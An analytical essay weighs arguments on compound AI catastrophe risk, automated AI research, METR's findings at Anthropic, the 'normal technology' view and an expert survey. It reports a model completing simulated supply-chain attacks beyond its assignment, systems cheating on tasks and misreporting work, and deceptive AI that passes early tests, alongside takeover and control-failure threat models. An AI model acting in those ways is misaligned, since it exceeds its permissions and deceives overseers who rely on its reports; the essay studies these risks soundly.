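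The chance that several conditions coincide can rise much faster than the chance of any one of them. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI able to cause mass harm, freedom for it to act for days without approval, and a failure of oversight. If, to use invented numbers, each condition has a 20% chance of being present and the three are independent, the chance that all three are present is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If each chance rises to 80%, the chance of all three rises to 51%.

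| Chance of each condition (all invented) | All three, if independent | All three, if one common cause drives them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | up to 20% |
| 40% | 6.4% | up to 40% |
| 60% | 22% | up to 60% |
| 80% | 51% | up to 80% |

If three independent conditions each start with a 20% probability and gain 10 percentage points a year, their joint probability is 6.4% after two years and 51% after six, without any single breakthrough. Over those six years, each condition becomes four times as likely, and the combination 64 times as likely. Someone in the second year could correctly call the danger remote at the time and still badly misjudge the trend.

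If a race between developers produces all three conditions whenever it produces one, their joint probability is 20% from the start and rises only fourfold. A common cause therefore increases the early danger but reduces the later jump, so an argument that relies heavily on both a shared cause and a sudden jump partly undercuts itself. The real conditions presumably fall between full independence and complete dependence.

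Dependence between the conditions can also lower the risk. If alarming capabilities prompt governments to strengthen oversight, the conditions tend to exclude one another, and their joint probability could be close to zero even if each has a 20% probability. But if each has an 80% probability, each has only a 20% chance of being absent. The chance that at least one is absent is then at most 60%, so the chance that all three hold together is at least 40%. Harm would still require something to go wrong while all three hold.

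### How AI could speed up AI research

Chan and colleagues consider the automation of AI research and development (R&D) the most important common cause. Better AI systems act as additional researchers, who produce better AI systems. If AI reached the level of human experts at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Developers could also apply software improvements to the research immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

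Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because the easy discoveries come first and extra researchers often duplicate work. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. In a standard simplified model, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces r doublings in the efficiency of AI software. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

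Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, an invented figure.

- With r = 0.8, the next two doublings take about 14 and 17 months, so progress fades.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- With r = 1.2, the next two take about 11 and 10 months.
- With r = 1.9, they take about 9 and 6 months.

According to Chan and colleagues, the last two values are the ends of the range that Ho and Whitfill estimated from historical data in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other obstacle appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

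But r cannot stay above 1 forever. With r = 1.9, each doubling in the example takes so much less time than the one before that an infinite number of them would fit into less than four years. The dispute is about how far AI gets before something stops the process.

Compute is the most serious potential bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if those tests need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the tests do need more. Data could also run short, because internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. The shortage matters less in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's attempts, but biology still needs slow experiments. Training runs that last three months or more also limit the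 speed of progress, as would any research task that machines failed to learn.

Chan and colleagues admit that the evidence on these obstacles is mixed and often indirect. They also allow for gentler outcomes, in which AI becomes superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, or speeds up safety research too. Their case for urgent preparation rests largely on the stakes and doesn't require an explosion to be likely.

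### What the capability tests show

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* says that METR originally found the horizon doubling about every seven months, and that its January 2026 revision confirmed a much faster trend since 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumed a doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

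The time horizon measure has become less useful as models have improved. METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models had reached that length by the spring. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add that nobody knows how long a model's time horizon would have to be for it to count as a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length would be enough. A long time horizon also does not show how much a model speeds up the people who use it. The Decoder makes the same point about a newer METR measure, which compares the costs of AI agents and human workers. Measuring the speedup would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

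In cybersecurity, dangerous capability and autonomy have already begun to appear together. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its assignment, without being asked. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Astra's result is more worrying than a high score on a hacking test because the model also exceeded its instructions. However, the attacks were simulated, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

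The evidence from biology is weaker. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found in a trial that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage in laboratory work. This counts against the idea that a chatbot can already enable an amateur to make pathogens. It doesn't show what newer models could do, or how much they would help a trained biologist. The dangerous capabilities are evidently not all advancing at the same pace, which makes a combination that needs all of them less likely to arrive soon.

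AI research itself has changed quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

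The systems still cheat on some tasks, misreport their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. These faults slow research down, but they are also the kind of behaviour that oversight has to catch, so they are not only evidence against the near-term view.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The evidence on speed improved in November 2026. In May, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model might mark the start of an acceleration, but warned that it was a single data point and could reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

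METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, which largely answers Todd's second worry. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

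However, the main figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

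The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence. If the employees were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals alongside a twofold gain for the company would suggest that something other than their labour was holding the company back. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next year, but it had little confidence in that finding.

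Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That is plausible, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement. METR has at least been willing to contradict Anthropic, finding in May that the company had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated R&D (METR, 2026).

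Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of its pace, and its public risk report in August had said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference between "not yet double" and "about double" is therefore much smaller than it sounds.

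METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing it would matter mainly because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when to take more precautions.

### Whether the acceleration is real and self-sustaining

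In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam disputed the acceleration, reading the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone allow a sceptical reading, with one jump at Mythos and otherwise little change of pace. He replies that the acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

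That addresses scepticism about Anthropic but not Naam's point about OpenAI. If benchmark scores climb while performance on real research stays flat, AI may be improving mainly at the parts of research that are easy to score. METR's evidence is also strongest for those parts.

A faster pace can also level off. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026), which Chan and colleagues draw on, finds that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level at which the feedback would sustain itself. Suppose each unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce another half unit, which produces another quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units, so the feedback doubles the original gain and then levels off. If each unit instead produces 0.9 of another, the total approaches ten, and if each produces a full unit, the total grows without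 limit.

Cunningham's result is therefore more reassuring about the present than about the next few years, because small improvements matter most when the feedback is already close to 1. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Estimating how close they are requires unpublished data, including how companies divide their spending between researchers, experiments and AI labour.

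More data may not settle the argument either. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or plateau as automation increases. The two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works, so each can fit the same new evidence into its own view. Someone who expects a compute bottleneck, for example, can accept that AI writes 80% of a company's code and still predict that experiments will soon limit progress. The most useful evidence would come from a company whose research labour grew much faster than its experimental compute, because the two sides predict different results there.

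### Whether the story needs too many steps

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, though readers tend to find added detail convincing. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, says such a scenario would require AI to have many more practical skills than it had, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society.

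The arithmetic is a good reason not to treat *AI 2027* as a prediction. It weakens the general claim less, because a critical combination can arise by many routes. For example, a domestic competitor could create the same pressure to hurry as a theft by China. If five independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be about 23%. Steps that share a cause are also more likely to occur together than multiplying their probabilities implies.

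This reply works only if the routes are separate. Many of them depend on automated research greatly accelerating AI, and if that doesn't happen, they all become slower or less likely together. Qureshi points to dangers that would remain, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which could happen without any broad transformation of the economy. The near-term view could therefore still hold if the intelligence-explosion argument fails, but there would be fewer routes to catastrophe and less reason to expect the conditions to arrive at the same time.

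The forecasters' record is another reason for caution. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the expected date of fully automated coding back by three to five years, partly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research beforehand. METR's report then surprised them in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They now think an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

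In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, a much more urgent warning than the one in his 2019 essay. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Even if such a system arrives in 2027, that date applies to only one part of the combination. For a takeover to happen, developers would also have to rely on the system before they could align or supervise it, and the system would have to gain enough control over computers, money or weapons that people could no longer shut it down.

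## The case that risks build slowly and society adapts

People who hold the adaptation view doubt that a more capable AI system would quickly gain control over anything important. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect AI to advance far beyond its 2025 level but think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

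The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* misled some readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that normal technologies can have large and unpredictable effects, as cars and social media did. Their central claim is that a long causal chain connects an improvement in AI to its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. The original essay describes what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. It also leaves out military AI, a serious gap for assessing compound risk because many proposed routes to catastrophe involve arms races and automated weapons.

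### Why a better model changes little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that people often treat together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a contract-checking program for solicitors. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. Diffusion of the contract-checking program would be well advanced only when law firms hired and charged differently because of it.

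Different things limit the speed of each process. The need for computing hardware slows invention, as does inventors' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor rely least on the limits to invention, because they argue that the effects on society would remain gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

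AI products take longer to develop when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Developers may also have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even each workplace, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

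AI spreads slowly partly because cautious buyers are often right. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In the tests, its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly identifying cases that doctors already suspected.

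Even a technology that works can take decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power had little visible effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people.

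An obvious weakness of the analogy is that electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, whereas AI may help firms redesign themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the slowest obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the last century, despite the clear drawbacks, because many organisations would have to agree to replace it. Their reply works well for air traffic control but is less convincing for a new company with no old system to replace.

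### What the adoption figures show

Adoption figures depend heavily on whether they measure access, occasional use or regular use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the gap between availability and use as "deployment is not diffusion". One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

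Newer figures for businesses also show fairly slow growth. In US Census data, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by about six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. Adoption often speeds up in its middle stage, so the date could be earlier. The measure is also crude, because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank, and a firm that tries a chatbot the same weight as one that reorganises around AI.

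Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

Software shows the same gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, because writing code is only part of producing software that people want. Suppose, for illustration, that a release takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the release takes about 73 hours, and the team can produce about 36% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would limit the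 gain to 67%.

The ceiling holds only while AI helps with coding alone, and it rises if AI learns to do the testing and design as well. The profit figures could likewise reflect either a delay or a permanent limit. Electrification, for example, looked disappointing for decades before its gains arrived.

### Where adoption is much faster

A national average can hide the few companies that matter most to the near-term view. The obvious example is Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code and does a fast-growing share of the research. Its measures are too different from the Census figures to compare directly, but the pace of change is clearly faster at Anthropic.

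AI companies avoid many of the usual obstacles to adopting AI because they build the tools themselves, their staff are enthusiasts, and a computer can check much of the work. Hospitals and courts can't copy those conditions quickly. But only a handful of companies would need to automate their research for an intelligence explosion to happen, so slow adoption in other industries would not prevent it.

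Narayanan and Kapoor originally claimed that AI's effects would be gradual however fast the methods improved, but their position has become more conditional. In 2025 they argued that external limits would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely. By July 2026, in the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurred. He still maintained that no achievement in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

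Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will study self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's effects. They see a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

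In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this result as early evidence from two case studies. The sample is small, and an agent that can't produce a good paper alone might still save a researcher months. The result is also compatible with the acceleration METR found at Anthropic on well-specified tasks.

### Which harms the view takes seriously

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about many of the same harms as Kasirzadeh. Their list includes discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance, a weaker press and the erosion of trust and democracy. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms deserve much more attention than an AI takeover.

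They say this shift in focus roughly matches her distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. But her account relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry about the ordinary behaviour of companies and governments that use AI to pursue their own interests. Unlike her, they also think the accumulated harm is unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious.

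They offer little argument for that last judgement. Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, whose harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality provoked socialist movements. Society did adapt, but that did little for the people who worked in the early factories. The precedent also comes from a period when employers and states needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end that need, so past adaptation is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than against Kasirzadeh's collapse.

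Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI, including specifying its tasks, monitoring it and dealing with its failures, much as factory work shifted from manual labour towards supervising machines. They prefer audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access to having a person approve every action, because either the approver stops checking carefully or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

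Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason firms keep AI under human control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. This seems right for unreliable systems. But as AI makes fewer mistakes, a firm gains less by paying people to supervise it, so the market pressure for human control would weaken just as the systems became able to do more. Regulation would then have to replace that pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor support such regulation, but it is a much less automatic safeguard.

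Their case against a takeover also depends on organisations trying technology in small jobs before giving it larger ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. A harder case is a system that behaves well in small jobs because it is waiting for a bigger one. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They may be right, but they can no longer rely on dangerous systems failing early, because a deceptive system would pass the early tests.

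### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Some people who fear superintelligence want to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would fail. The knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance. Restriction could also leave most applications dependent on a few approved models, and one flaw could then expose all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

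Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society better at coping with harm, wherever it comes from. They borrow this emphasis on resilience from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and money for defenders. Most of these measures would help whether or not superintelligence is near. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one exception is encouraging open models, which would spread power more widely but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They are not against regulation in general, and a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

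RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that investing in resilience could also give a country a competitive advantage. A country that loses the race to develop advanced AI might still do better in the long run than the winner if it suffers less disruption. RAND expects this advantage to matter more as AI risks become more severe, systemic and likely to spread.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the slow-diffusion argument for jobs but not for safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that AI has dangers even its developers can't foresee, and that these justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether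 a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent comes from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA without restricting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim the transition will be painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds knocked major websites offline, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

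Their concession about attackers leaves a problem for the adaptation view, because the inertia that delays AI's effects on the economy also delays defences. Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers can use a new capability four months after it appears, while a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable software. The hospital is exposed for 14 months. A restriction that delays attackers by another three months would cut the exposure to 11 months, while halving the replacement time would cut it to five.

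The example favours resilience only if someone can halve the replacement time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this might not happen, because resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to act together. Decades of added veto points and procedures have made the US government bad at such coordination, and restricting a few companies requires far less of it. They conclude that governments should fix the normal process of policymaking. That is a sensible aim, but it means their view depends partly on a reform they describe as hard.

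### Whether institutions keep pace

Recent AI laws give a rough measure of institutional speed.

| Law | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Lets the European Commission enforce the rules on developers | August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Sets duties for uses such as hiring and for AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028 |
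| New York's RAISE Act | Sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced models | Registration from November 2026, in effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Resembles the New York law but adds third-party audits | Passed in the first half of 2026 |

The EU postponed its first set of duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 16-fold in that time. This calculation only illustrates the difference in pace between regulation and AI progress.

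If AI spreads slowly through the economy, some laws are less late than they look. A rule about AI in hiring has to arrive before employers come to depend on such systems, which may be years after a model can first do the work. The rule can trail the best models by two years and still be in time for most workplaces. Rules to prevent cyberattacks can't come that late, because the danger begins when attackers get the capability.

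Institutions also correct some harms much faster than others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When Cruise had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, it lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies faced much weaker pressure, because researchers still disagree about how much harm their algorithms cause. Compound risks are likely to resemble social media in this respect. If a bank's model, a supplier's software and a false rumour together cause a panic, the bank and the supplier can blame each other or the rumour.

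Governments can act quickly when they bypass the usual process. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #170* that the White House indefinitely postponed a planned executive order on AI, which left American policy ad hoc. In *AI #175*, written when Anthropic's Fable model returned after a few weeks offline, he complains of a new precedent under which officials can order a model taken down at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. The government evidently could stop a model quickly, but that speed helps little if officials misjudge the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that neglecting resilience would push governments into more burdensome and less effective measures.

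Company policies can change faster than laws, but not always towards more safety. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A promise that a company can withdraw when competition increases offers the least protection when competition is strong, which is the situation that worries people who hold the near-term view.

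Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies also competed at the expense of safety until regulators made them bear the costs. But accidents in those industries were local, and regulators had decades to learn from them. The precedent is much less useful if an early AI accident could be irreversible.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, researchers from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* then worked with the researcher Nicholas Carlini on a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which *Asterisk* published that November.

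Much of their agreement depends on a demanding definition of "strong AGI": AI that can do virtually everything people can, including learning and adapting to new situations, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over some, and research to speed up, but not explosively. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

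They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. The first prediction is well on its way to coming true. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests they named, rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

Both groups also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but this agreement looks less secure. The *AI 2027* group agreed "only barely", with individual medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The AI Futures Project now expects an automated researcher in 2027, which is a narrower achievement than strong AGI but the one the group thinks would make progress accelerate dramatically.

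The shared policy advice doesn't depend on those dates. The *Asterisk* statement calls for independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. Its authors agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and want information about AI capabilities to reach the public quickly. Companies are still far from that standard, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

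*AI 2027* argues that automated research could overcome most obstacles to AI progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from the real world at the pace the world allows. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The guide adds that if he and Kapoor are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

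Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with *AI 2027* about how long the safeguards would last. They regard alignment as one useful defence among several, and expect monitoring and limits on access to provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If *AI 2027* is right, a long record of successful control over ordinary AI would be weak evidence that the same methods would work on strong AGI.

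## What surveyed experts expect by 2030

The three positions have too few defenders to show what specialists in general expect. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a wider group of 272 experts in 37 countries how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would cause between late 2025 and late 2030. On average, the experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before.

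This result is weaker support for the near-term view than it appears, because the definition of catastrophe includes losses that a large economy could absorb. Forecasters who consider only mass death give far lower figures.

### How the study worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The core team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran one round a month from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Repeated rounds help remove disagreements that come only from misreading a question.

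The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it passed any one of several thresholds, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that leads the project, experts were told to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm.

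The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, so one expert may have pictured compulsory audits and another a voluntary code.

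### The main results

The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
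| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" refers to people deliberately using AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. The intervals measure how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

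Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) misread the five risks with the highest average severity as the five most likely to cause catastrophe. Average severity depends on all five levels of harm, and some risks outside the top five had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, one of the five. These included misaligned AI, at about 17%, and governance failure, where rules and oversight don't keep up with AI, at about 14%. Axios also opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI that "could kill millions", but a $100 billion loss with no deaths would meet the same definition.

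Pragmatic mitigations lowered the estimates for every risk, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%. The estimates were 12% each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralisation and the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

Three of those five are slow processes, which might suggest that experts expect ordinary policy to work better against sudden dangers, though the difference is small. They estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe by 39% for power centralisation and by 44% for dangerous capabilities. One expert called power centralisation perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The estimated reduction for competitive dynamics was much larger, at 58%, so the experts seem to think that modest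 measures could make a race much less dangerous.

The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues worry that competition could cause both groups to fail, because developers under pressure from rivals also have a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

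### Slow erosion or a short time to act

Saeri and colleagues published three to five written comments on each risk. They didn't count how many experts agreed with each comment, and the same person may have written several. The comments are therefore useful for the arguments they contain, but they can't show how many experts shared those arguments.

Some experts expected slow damage. One feared a "slow burn" of mass job loss that policymakers would fail to address, followed by large government deficits and civil unrest. Another said growing reliance on AI would gradually erode human judgment, and that this would become very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI.

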